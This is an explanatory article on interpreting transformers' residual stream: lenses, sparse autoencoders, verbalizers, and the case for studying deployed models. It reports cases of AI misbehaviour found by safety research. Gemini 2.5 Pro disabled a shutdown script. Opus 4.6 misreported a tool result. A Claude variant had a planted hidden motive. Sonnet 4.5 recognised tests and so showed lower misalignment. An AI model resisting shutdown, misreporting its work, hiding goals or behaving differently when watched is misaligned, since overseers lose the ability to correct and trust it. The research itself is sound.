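# Interpreting the Residual Stream of Pretrained Transformers Without Retraining or Changing Them

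## What the residual stream is, and what it means to leave a model unchanged

A transformer is the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. It produces text one piece at a time, and to choose each piece it passes its input through a stack of layers, often several dozen. For each position in the text, the model keeps a vector, which is a list of several hundred to tens of thousands of numbers. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. It is the only channel between layers, so anything a late layer uses from an early one must pass through it.

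The residual stream is an obvious place to look for what a model is computing. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, disagree about how to study this. Some read the streams of models that companies have already trained and deployed, and leave those models unchanged. Others doubt that such after-the-fact (post-hoc) readings should be trusted, and would rather train models from the start so that people can follow the computation (built-in interpretability). To judge between these approaches, we need to know what the stream contains and what counts as leaving a model unchanged.

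### From text to a prediction

The models discussed here are decoder transformers, in which the computation at each position can use earlier text but not later text. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix holds one row of numbers for each vocabulary entry. The row for the current token becomes the starting value of the stream at that position, so the stream initially holds little more than the identity of one token. Older models also add a vector for the position. Most recent ones introduce position during attention instead of adding it to the stream, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*.

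Each layer then takes two steps. The first, attention, is the only one that moves information between positions. An attention head computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, takes a weighted average of projections of their streams, and adds a projection of that average to the current stream. Several heads do this in parallel, and their outputs add together. The second step, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It projects the vector into a wider space, typically four times as wide, applies a non-linear function (the simplest one sets negative numbers to zero), and projects the result back to the width of the stream.

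Write hₖ for the stream after layer k. The update, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set it out, is:

hₖ′ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁)

hₖ = hₖ′ + MLPₖ(hₖ′)

Substitute each layer's line into the next and the whole run becomes one sum. With aₖ for the attention output of layer k, mₖ for its MLP output, and n layers in all:

hₙ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + aₙ + mₙ

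No layer overwrites the stream, so what layer 3 adds is still in the total at layer 30 unless a layer in between adds its negative. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the Anthropic paper that set out this view, reports hints that some neurons and attention heads do this to clear space for later use. It also describes layers as "reading" from the stream and "writing" to it. These terms are still in use, and mean only that a layer multiplies the stream by a matrix on the way in and adds a vector to it on the way out.

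The last step turns hₙ, the final stream, into a prediction. The unembedding matrix has one row per vocabulary token. A token's score is the dot product of its row with hₙ, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The softmax function then converts all the scores into probabilities.

A stream of three numbers, a single layer and a vocabulary of two tokens are enough to show the bookkeeping, leaving normalisation aside for a moment. Let the embedding be (1, 0, 0), the attention output (0, 2, 0) and the MLP output (0, 0, −1). They sum to (1, 2, −1). Token A has the unembedding row (0, 1, 0), so its score is 2. Token B has the row (1, 0, 1), so its score is 1 − 1 = 0. Softmax gives A about 88 percent. Because the final stream is a sum, each score splits exactly into what each component put there:

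| Component | Vector it adds | Share of A's score | Share of B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Attention | (0, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| MLP | (0, 0, −1) | 0 | −1 |
| Total | (1, 2, −1) | 2 | 0 |

All of A's score comes from attention. B's score is zero because the embedding raises it by one and the MLP lowers it by one. Elhage and colleagues found that in real models the embedding's share often carries statistics about which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

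Normalisation complicates this a little. Before each attention step, each MLP and the unembedding, a standard model rescales the stream to keep its numbers in a workable range. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. A common variant, RMSNorm, skips the mean and divides by the root mean square. An analyst can fold everything except the division into the neighbouring weights, because those operations are fixed. The divisor depends on the whole vector. In the example, the root mean square of (1, 2, −1) is 1.41, so A's score shrinks from 2 to 1.41. Removing the MLP's output lowers the divisor to 1.29, which raises A's score to 1.55, even though the MLP contributed nothing to that score. The split still holds for any given input, because every component has the same divisor, but it doesn't fully predict the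 effect of removing a component, which can also change the divisor.

### Why the numbers do not explain themselves

In the toy model the second coordinate stood for token A, but in a trained model a single coordinate need not stand for anything. This is because we can change all the numbers in the stream without changing the model's outputs, by applying a rotation to every matrix that writes to the stream and undoing it in every matrix that reads from it. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, did this to a transformer after modifying its normalisation so that rotation would not affect it. The loss, a measure of prediction error, barely changed, and by less than it does when the same model is trained from a different random start.

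In a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream 1,280 numbers wide, researchers found that a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that reached extreme values, which should not happen if all directions are alike. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights in training, because it treats each weight separately and so favours the axes along which the computer happens to store them. The extreme values are therefore probably a by-product of training arithmetic.

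Models trained separately show how arbitrary the coordinates are. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared copies of Pythia-70m, a small open model, that differed in their random initialization. McCann fitted a sparse autoencoder (a separate network that rewrites a stream vector as a sum of a few learned parts) to one copy and applied it to another. It reconstructed the second copy's stream worse than a constant guess would have. After one rotation, estimated from a single batch of activations, it did almost as well as it had on the first copy. The copies held much the same content in different coordinates. A tool built for one model may therefore be useless on its retrained successor until someone realigns it, though nobody has yet repeated this experiment at the scale of the leading models.

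So researchers look for directions instead of coordinates. A feature is a direction in activation space that represents one property or concept, and the dot product of the stream with that direction measures how strongly the property is present. In this view, a stream vector is a weighted sum of feature directions. Barez and colleagues also require that pushing the stream along a feature's direction should change the model's behaviour to match.

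However, according to the superposition hypothesis, there may be far more features than dimensions. Only two perpendicular directions fit in a plane, but three fit if they are 120 degrees apart. Unit vectors in those three directions have a dot product of −½ with each other, so a test for one feature also responds when another is active. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a great many directions fit with much smaller overlaps, and the interference stays tolerable as long as few features are active at once. There is good reason to expect this crowding. Elhage and colleagues calculated in 2021 that at the midpoint of a 50-layer model, the layers below contain a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the layers above.

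Superposition in large models remains a hypothesis. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues point out that this can happen even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Methods that extract features can also return plausible ones where no superposition exists. Some of what models represent does not lie along straight directions, so the weighted sum is a useful approximation with known failures.

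The way the stream encodes concepts also changes with depth, which the one-layer toy model can't show. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, built a direction for each of 201 mathematical concepts by averaging activations on texts about the concept and subtracting the average over all concepts. The cosine between a concept's directions in adjacent layers was 0.88 to 0.90, where 1 means no change and 0 means a right angle. Directions built from randomly pooled texts drifted at the same rate, so the drift is a property of the stream rather than of mathematical concepts. Much of the drift was shared across concepts. For layers four apart, a single map fitted on three quarters of the concepts raised the cosine for the remaining quarter from between 0.58 and 0.79 to between 0.79 and 0.91. Gangloff used the same texts at every layer,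 which may inflate these figures.

Over longer stretches of layers, a concept's direction changes drastically. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, followed 17 concepts through 29 models and compared each concept's direction at the start and end of the main stretch of layers in which it takes shape. The average cosine was 0.285, whereas estimation noise alone would give 0.970. This is consistent with Gangloff, because Henry divides a model's full depth into a little over two such stretches per concept, so each covers a good part of the network and small turns add up. The residual-stream vectors also grow longer with depth, as *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) notes, so vectors from different layers do not share a scale. A reading method that is right for the last layer can therefore be badly wrong in the middle layers.

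### Hewitt's objection

Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the residual stream "has a deeply linear structure", and many later papers cite the phrase to justify their methods. John Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, thinks researchers should stop doing this. In a short note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, he asks what the stream is supposed to be linear in.

The residual stream is a sum of the layers' outputs, each with weight one, but that alone does not make it easy to interpret. A network with no residual connections is also a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with weight one on the latest layer and zero on the rest, and nobody thinks this makes it easy to interpret. Linearity would be useful if it let us predict the effect of a change, but adding a vector v at a middle layer does not move the final stream by v or by some simple function of v. Every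 later layer receives a different input, and because of the non-linear step in the MLP and the division in the normalisation, its output changes in ways that no fixed rule of addition captures. Attention also mixes in other positions.

The toy model illustrates this. Suppose its MLP takes the second coordinate, subtracts 1, replaces a negative result with zero, and writes the negative of that into the third coordinate. With the attention output in place, the second coordinate is 2, so the MLP writes −1, as before. According to the table, attention contributes nothing to B's score. But if we delete the attention output, the MLP receives (1, 0, 0) and writes nothing, so the final stream is (1, 0, 0) and B's score rises from 0 to 1. Attention was therefore lowering B's score through the MLP. The table correctly broke down the final sum, but it was a poor guide to the effect of removing a component.

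Real models can respond even less smoothly. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took two prompts, replaced the stream of one just after the first layer with a gradually changing blend of both, and measured how far the final stream moved. When the prompts called for different continuations ("The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in" instead of "very"), the final stream barely moved at first, then jumped, then barely moved again. When the prompts were nearly synonymous, it moved roughly in proportion to the blend. The jumps grew sharper with training and with model size, across models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Networks with the same architecture but random weights responded almost linearly, so the plateaus on either side of the jump come from training. The team saw similar behaviour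 in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

Two points hold despite Hewitt's objection. The scores are linear in the final stream once the model has normalised it, so splitting a score by component is sound there. Adding vectors to the stream also often changes behaviour in sensible ways. Hewitt suspects that residual connections make functions that respond this way easier to learn, but insists that the evidence must come from experiments rather than the architecture diagram. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) provides some experimental evidence. It reports that a fixed linear map of the incoming stream accounts for most of what a layer writes, and that a pure rotation accounts for most of the map's effect. This regularity was measured in particular models, and a method can rely on it only as far as those measurements extend.

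The original claim was also narrower than its reputation suggests. Elhage and colleagues derived their results for models with at most two layers and no MLPs, setting normalisation aside, and they said that the linear treatment does not extend through an MLP. Hewitt is right about the inference others have drawn from that claim.

### A test for "unchanged"

A frozen model is a trained model whose weights and architecture the interpreter leaves unchanged. To test this, the interpreter can detach the tool and run the same inputs again. The model must give exactly the outputs it gave before the tool was attached. Because models usually choose words partly at random, the test has to compare the scores the model gives to possible next words, or fix the random seed.

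| What the interpreter does | Outputs with the tool attached | Outputs with the tool detached | Model unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the stream | Same | Same | Yes |
| Trains a separate tool on recorded activations | Same | Same | Yes |
| Edits the stream during a run | Different | Same | Borderline |
| Fine-tunes the model | Different | Different, unless the old weights return | No |
| Inserts a new layer | Different | Same only if the old weights were left alone | No |
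| Pretrains a new model | No original to compare | No original to compare | No |

Reading the residual stream means copying the vector out while the model runs, which doesn't affect the model or its computation. Training a separate tool to interpret the vector also leaves the model unchanged, because the training updates only the tool. Zhang and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders this way, as independent modules that researchers attach to a frozen model. The same is true of a second language model that learns to describe activations in sentences. But if researchers feed a tool's output back into the stream, they are editing the stream rather than only reading it.

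Fine-tuning continues a model's training and changes its weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it leaves the original matrices in place and trains small additions to them. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) measured how much LoRA changed the activations in a model with four parallel residual streams. They drifted by 7 to 13 percent at the first layer, and the drift increased with depth. A tool built on the original activations would therefore be applied to different ones after fine-tuning.

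Inserting a layer changes the model more. A concept bottleneck, for instance, routes the prediction through a set of named concepts, so the output depends on the inserted layer. Pretraining again, even with the same recipe, produces a different model and, based on McCann's evidence, probably one with different internal coordinates.

An explanation that holds only while a LoRA addition or inserted layer is in place describes the modified model, not the original. This is true even if removing the addition restores the old outputs, as it does for LoRA and often for an inserted layer. A method therefore passes the test only if its explanation still describes the model while it does its usual job with the tool detached.

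Rotation is an edge case. The rotated model of 2023 had different weights, and its outputs matched the original's except for rounding, so it narrowly misses the requirement that they match exactly. Rotating an analyst's private copy does no harm, and neither does folding normalisation into its weights, provided the original stays in service.

Steering is the true borderline case, though it passes the test as worded. It adds a vector to the model's stream during a run. In Gangloff's version, the vector added at each position is α·n·u, where u is a direction, n is the typical length of the activations at that layer, and α is the intensity. Setting α to zero restores the original model exactly. Gangloff relies on this to compare each steered text with an unsteered one generated from the same prompt and seed.

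Steering leaves the weights frozen but is meant to change what the model does, and at high intensities Gangloff's models wrote gibberish. Whether it counts as leaving the model unchanged depends on how it is used. Researchers can steer a copy for the length of a run to test whether a direction has the effect attributed to it, and the model in service stays as it was. The same is true of ablation, which removes a component or direction during a run. But if a steering vector stays on for users, the model behaves differently for them, and whoever deploys it has to test it again as they would any other modified model.

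## The case for interpreting the models already in use

One reason to interpret frozen models is that people already depend on them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes his long-run aim as a "brain scan" for state-of-the-art models that would have a high chance of finding problems such as a tendency to deceive or a weakness that lets users get around safeguards. Developers would scan a model, train it to fix what they found, and scan it again, much as a doctor uses an MRI before and after prescribing a drug. Anthropic's stated goal is that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

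Disappointment led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to a similar position. In late 2025 the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Neel Nanda (2025), a member of the team, explains the change in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He argues that researchers should test their work on concrete tasks with today's models instead of pursuing a complete understanding of any of them.

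Anthropic and DeepMind differ on how much understanding is within reach, but they agree on which models to study. Neither lays out its reasons as a single argument, but they come down to five premises:

1. The models people depend on are ordinary transformers.
2. What needs explaining is the particular model in use, with the faults its own training gave it.
3. A readable substitute is a different model, so an explanation of it need not hold for the original.
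4. Retraining a model to make it readable costs money, may lose ability, and makes earlier test results obsolete.
5. A tool that works on any trained transformer will also work on the next one.

### Most models in use are ordinary transformers

Zhang and colleagues call the decoder transformer the predominant framework for current state-of-the-art language models, and Amodei says developers usually choose some variant of the transformer. Some variants are dense models, in which every token passes through the same MLP in each layer. Others are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many MLPs and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Both kinds add each layer's output to the residual stream, so a tool that reads the stream can be used on both. Companies publish few details about their leading closed models, so the evidence that those models are transformers comes from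 general remarks like Amodei's.

Most interpretability tools explain how a model chose one token, but people now use these models as agents. An agent may write thousands of tokens of reasoning, run programs and act on the results, and each token it samples becomes input to the next step. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concedes that, partly for this reason, most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that matter most today.

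DeepMind responds by using whatever methods work, including ones that don't involve the residual stream. In one experiment, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve maths problems in a computer terminal and told it that the machine would shut down before it had finished them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning showed that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and comply, although its behaviour had looked like self-preservation. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. This is a good argument for studying the model in use, but the case for reading its activations depends on there being faults that researchers cannot explain from its text.

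### Each model has faults of its own

Amodei compares training a model to growing a plant. Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training algorithm, but they do not design the resulting mechanisms. General knowledge of transformers is therefore not enough to diagnose a fault in a particular one. Anthropic found a clear example while auditing Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026.

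Early versions of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. In one example from the *System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests of the model, it replied in Russian to a user who wrote that their mother was asleep in the next room, that they were up at 3 a.m. drinking vodka, and that they felt like dying.

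Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report that the model still replied in Russian when they changed "vodka" to "champagne", so it didn't need the word "vodka" to do so. Anthropic's auditors had applied a verbalizer, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in sentences, to the residual stream at each token. The prompt begins "Mom is sleeping in the next room", and at "next", several words before "vodka", the description included "the text opens with Russian". At "sitting", it included "signals a user message in broken English, likely translated from Russian". A sparse autoencoder feature for Russia, which raises the scores of tokens such as "Russia" and "Moscow", also became active at "next".

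The auditors then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. They searched the verbalizer's descriptions for language names. The language of the eventual reply appeared persistently, well before the model began writing in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. A verbalizer that mentioned foreign languages at random would not produce this pattern. However, the model switched languages in all five conversations, so this sample cannot be used to estimate how often the same representation arises without a switch.

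The reading "the text opens with Russian" is literally false, because the text opens in English. Verbalizers often get such details wrong, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading their output for themes, especially themes that recur over many tokens. Anthropic made this verbalizer by fine-tuning an early snapshot of Opus 4.6, which may have had the same fault. If so, the verbalizer could have read Russian into an activation that did not contain it. The sparse autoencoder is a useful second check because it is much simpler and less able to make inferences of its own.

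The user's supposed native language appeared so early, and on such thin evidence, that the researchers suspected a defect in the training data. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from prompts paired with example replies. If someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language, training on these pairs would teach the model to look for faint signs of the user's "real" language and answer in it. The researchers later found such pairs in the training data.

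Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the discovery corroborated their hypothesis. Anthropic's plain-language summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), makes the stronger claim that the data caused the behaviour. That is probably right, but the direct test would be to retrain without the faulty pairs and see whether the switching stops.

A readable substitute could have helped with only part of this. Auditors who already suspected the mismatched pairs could train small readable models with and without them, to check that such data can produce language switching. A substitute trained on clean data would not have switched languages, while one trained on the same flawed data might have switched, perhaps in response to different cues. Neither could have shown that Opus 4.6 was representing a Russian speaker by the sixth word of the prompt, the observation that pointed to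 the data.

Supporters of small readable models can reply that many mechanisms occur in more than one model. For example, Elhage and colleagues found attention heads in two-layer models that locate an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Researchers later found such heads in much larger models. DeepMind's team accepts that small models can support great projects, but holds such projects to a higher standard because researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that do not generalise. How much a small model helps depends on what one wants to explain. Copying earlier text is useful to almost any language model, so training repeatedly produces the mechanism, but there is no similar reason to expect a small model to reproduce a fault that another model acquired from one batch of mistranslated data.

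A sceptic might also ask why the auditors needed the activations when they could have searched the data, where the fault was. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine what preset question would have led them to the same observation. That claim seems a little strong, because anyone who sees a reply in Russian might check whether the model represents the user as Russian. But they would have had less reason to check the words before "vodka".

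Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an AI auditor could find a hidden motive that Anthropic had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with a verbalizer, which describes activations in words, and less than 3 percent of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. When the auditor could search the pretraining text, which included the planted documents that gave the model its motive, a simple search worked well and the verbalizer added nothing. Reading activations is thus most useful when nobody knows what to search for or where. Even then, a 15 percent success rate is too low to detect most problems reliably.

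### A readable substitute is a different model

Even if a developer trains a readable model that behaves just like the original, it might work differently inside. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can give identical outputs while one relies on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. The two may then give different outputs on inputs that nobody tested.

In another episode from the Opus 4.6 audit, auditors gave the model a problem whose answer was 491 and rigged its code tool to return 492. The model reported 491, as if the tool had returned it. Sparse autoencoder features related to deception were active, so the auditors considered whether the model was lying. They then built an attribution graph, which estimates how features influence one another and the output. According to the graph, the model had worked out 491 while reading the question, and this earlier answer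 outweighed the tool's result. Anthropic concluded that the false report was not intentional deception, though features for deception did become active just afterwards. Studying a substitute model that also said 491 would not have shown the auditors why the original did, because the substitute might have had a different reason.

The best answer to this premise is to connect the substitute model to the original. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) describes models trained with nearly all their weights set to zero. On a set of simple tasks, the part of the network needed for each task was about 16 times smaller than in a dense model with similar prediction error. The researchers can also train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, joining the two with "bridges", which are linear maps that convert the activations of one model into those of the other.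 They train the sparse model so that a network combining layers from both models still predicts text well.

Bridges between the sparse and dense models weaken the premise but do not refute it. They turn an explanation found in the sparse model into a specific hypothesis about the dense one. Good predictions from a mixture of the two models' layers show that information can pass between the models, but the sparse layers might still compute the same result in a different way. To test the hypothesis, researchers would need to intervene on the dense model's residual stream.

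### Retraining has a price

DeepMind's team acknowledges some progress on inherently interpretable models but sees "no signs that the techniques will become cheap enough" for frontier models. Even if retraining were free and preserved the model's abilities, it would produce an untested model. Barez and colleagues raise this problem for models that change after deployment, because their test results describe an earlier version. Retraining a model to make it readable may change it much more than an update does.

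But developers already retest routinely. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6 during training. Some did better on tests related to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and others on hacking or autonomous work. To be cautious, the company counted the highest score that any snapshot achieved. These differences within one training run confirm that test results do not carry over safely from one version of a model to another. However, a developer that was going to train a new model anyway could make that one readable and lose no test results. The argument from testing therefore applies only to the model now in use, and the case against making its successor readable has to rest on the added expense and the loss of ability.

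Another worry is that interpretability tools could make opaque models seem acceptable, which would give companies less reason to pay for readable ones and entrench the problem the research was meant to solve. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly complains that much of AI safety research has settled for marginal improvements and no longer aims at anything that could solve the problem. Another commenter replies that most progress in the world comes from marginal improvements, but neither offers data.

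Supporters can add that companies will deploy opaque models whether or not anyone studies them, and that studying them sometimes reduces confidence in them. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had dropped to zero, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the residual stream, the rate rose to about 8 percent. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns that side effects of steering are hard to rule out in such work, so the exact figure is uncertain. But the original zero was clearly not evidence of safety, and Anthropic learned this by studying the model it was about to release. It is not yet known whether such findings make companies more willing to pay for readable models.

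### A tool for one model can serve the next

The last premise is that work on these methods can be reused on new models. Methods for reading the residual stream need a trained transformer and its activations, and almost every new model provides both. Even tools fitted to one snapshot of a model can work on other snapshots from its development. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one snapshot of Opus 4.6 and checked that its reconstruction error and sparsity remained stable on others. The verbalizer made from an early snapshot still gave relevant and useful descriptions of later ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report good transfer between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they did not study it carefully.

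These models are all closely related. McCann's experiment with Pythia suggests that a tool fitted to one model can fail completely on another trained separately from scratch, until someone realigns it. Mostly the methods for making tools carry over to a new generation of models, and they vary greatly in how much work they take. The steering vector for Sonnet 4.5 came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, so making another for the next model is easy. The main stage of training a verbalizer for Gemma-3-27B took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and that model is much smaller than the leading ones.

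A method can also work on every model and still not be very useful. DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which continued to work when researchers scaled them up to frontier models. The team had predicted that probes (small classifiers that detect one labelled property) would work better on unfamiliar inputs if they were built on sparse autoencoder features, but mostly they did not. On Sonnet 4.5, sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple steering vector. DeepMind's team still values them for discovering things that nobody thought to look for, as in the language-switching case, but has made them a lower priority.

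Barez and colleagues raise the same doubt about the whole field. Many researchers assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes the model safer, but this assumption is largely untested. They propose asking whether each method helps with a practical task, such as detecting deception, and whether people could do the task just as well without the method.

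## Reading the stream through the model's own vocabulary

A language model's unembedding matrix converts the final residual-stream vector into a score for each vocabulary token. A lens applies the same matrix to the stream at an earlier layer, producing a ranked list of tokens for any layer and position. This doesn't require labeled examples or a list of concepts chosen in advance.

The unembedding fits only the last layer, and the directions that represent concepts change between layers. The logit lens does not correct for this. The tuned lens learns a correction by predicting the model's output, and the Jacobian lens derives one from how small changes to the stream affect the model's output at the current and later positions.

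### How the three lenses work

A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens in 2020. It takes hₖ, the stream after layer k, normalises it as the model normalises the final stream, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W:

logit lens scores = W · norm(hₖ)

*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the Hugging Face website, points out that these are the scores the model would give if all the later layers added nothing. That assumption is a fair approximation when only a few layers remain. In earlier layers, the directions the lens compares with the stream may mean something different.

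Nora Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens in 2023. It gives each layer a matrix Aₖ and a constant vector bₖ:

tuned lens scores = W · norm(Aₖhₖ + bₖ)

Training adjusts Aₖ and bₖ to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's own next-token probabilities for the same text.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, comes from Anthropic. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from a small change to the stream at layer k and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers, and attention carries it to later positions, so it shifts the final stream at position t and at every position t′ after it. A Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes such a shift: each entry gives the change in one output number per unit of change in one input number. The lens uses the average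 of these matrices over prompts and over all pairs of positions with t′ ≥ t:

Jₖ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₖ,t]

Jacobian lens scores = W · norm(Jₖhₖ)

The team averaged the derivatives over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each, drawn from text that resembles pretraining data. A derivative from a single prompt mixes an activation's general effect on the model's output with its effect specific to that prompt, and averaging is supposed to keep only the general effect. The team took the derivatives at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes made the lists noisier.

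A stream of two numbers can show how the logit lens and the Jacobian lens differ. Let h = (2, 1) at some middle layer, and let J swap the two coordinates. The unembedding rows are (0, 1) for "orange" and (1, 0) for "edly". We leave out normalisation because it would not change how either lens ranks the two tokens.

| Lens | Vector that meets the unembedding | Score for "orange" | Score for "edly" |
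|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (2, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Jacobian lens | (1, 2) | 2 | 1 |

The activation is the same in both rows, but the lenses treat its first coordinate differently. The logit lens treats it as if it were in the last layer, where it supports "edly". The Jacobian lens first applies J, which reflects that the later layers usually move whatever is in the first coordinate into the second, where it supports "orange". So at this layer, (1, 0) is the direction for "orange". The model may still write "edly", because the remaining layers can add support for it. The Jacobian lens estimates what an activation tends to make the model output across many contexts, which may not be the next token in this one.

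### Citrus fruits and a crooked painting

Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied an unrelated sentence, "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall." They applied the Jacobian lens at the token "ook", in the middle of "crookedly". At some intermediate layers, the top tokens were words like "fruit", "thinking", "imagine" and "focused". "Orange" ranked first over a range of layers, with "lemon" sometimes close behind. In the last few layers, the top token became "edly", which completes the word.

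The prompt mentioned citrus fruits, so "orange" might be an after-effect of those words. To check this, the team ran many trials with different concepts. The target concept ranked first somewhere in the readings in a substantial share of the trials that told the model to think about it, less often when the prompt told the model to ignore it, and almost never when the prompt left it out. But the team also found that merely mentioning a concept can bring it up almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. The citrus result is therefore weak evidence that the model follows the instruction, but it shows that the lens can pick up content unrelated to the text the model is writing.

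A second version of the experiment is harder to explain as an echo of the prompt. Sonnet 4.5 copied the same sentence while evaluating 3² − 2, and the list at "ook" went from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then, at later layers, to "seven". In Claude Opus 4.5, the team followed the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 through the layers. The number 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42 somewhat later, and finally 49, which is the order in which one has to compute them.

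The lens also shows assessments the model has not written down. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes "ERROR" appearing as Claude reads code with a bug that nobody has pointed out, and "injection" and "fake" as it reads search results that contain a hidden attempt to manipulate it. These are selected examples, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that they could not interpret the top tokens at some positions and layers.

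### Why the tuned lens skips ahead

One of the team's test prompts required Sonnet 4.5 to identify the planet Mars before answering "red". The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but in the first 58% of the model's layers it gave fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the model onward.

Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens is so good at predicting the model's output that it can obscure the intermediate steps. If an early activation contains information about what kind of token the answer will be, the best way to match the output is to predict the most likely token of that kind immediately. The intermediate steps sometimes appear further down the tuned lens's list, below its predictions of the output.

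Neel Nanda gives a more general explanation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. A map fitted from one layer to the end of the network captures everything that usually follows from a concept, including conclusions the model has not yet computed. A derivative measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that further computation.

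A simplified example shows how a fitted map and an average derivative can give different results. Suppose the strength of "spider" in the stream is always either 0 or 3, and later layers add 3 to the score for "eight" whenever that strength exceeds 1.5. A straight line through the two cases has a slope of 1, so a fitted map turns "spider" into "eight". But a tiny change to the strength, starting from 0 or from 3, has no effect on "eight", so the average derivative is 0 and a lens built on it leaves "spider" as it is. Real responses are smoother, though the plateaus that Janiak and colleagues found between pairs of prompts have a similar shape.

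Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, complicate this explanation. They point to a theorem by the statistician Charles Stein. For a single number x with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and a reasonably smooth function f, it states:

E[f′(x)] = Cov(f(x), x) / Var(x)

The left side is the average derivative, and the right side is the slope of the best-fitting line. The same holds for vectors, so if activations were Gaussian, the Jacobian lens would be a fitted map that predicts the average of the final streams at the present and later positions. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that activations are notoriously non-Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues allow for this, and in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, they measured a gap between the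 Jacobian lens and the fitted map that grows toward the early layers.

Nanda's contrast between derivatives and fitted maps therefore depends on how far real activations depart from a Gaussian. It may matter as much that the tuned lens is fitted only to next-token predictions, while the Jacobian lens also counts effects on later tokens. In Nanda's example, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", models look up "basketball" at the token "Jordan", long before they output it, and it is not a likely next word there. He also notes that versions of the Jacobian lens that count only the present token scored only slightly better than the logit lens in Anthropic's tests.

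### Anthropic's comparison of the lenses

Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts to compare the lenses. Each prompt required a known intermediate concept that appeared neither in the prompt nor as the predicted output. The sets covered multi-step facts, associations, translation, order of operations in arithmetic, rhyming poetry and typing errors. A lens recovered a concept at k if the concept was among its top k tokens at any layer. The team combined the recovery rates for many values of k into one score, which would be 1 for a lens that always ranked the concept first.

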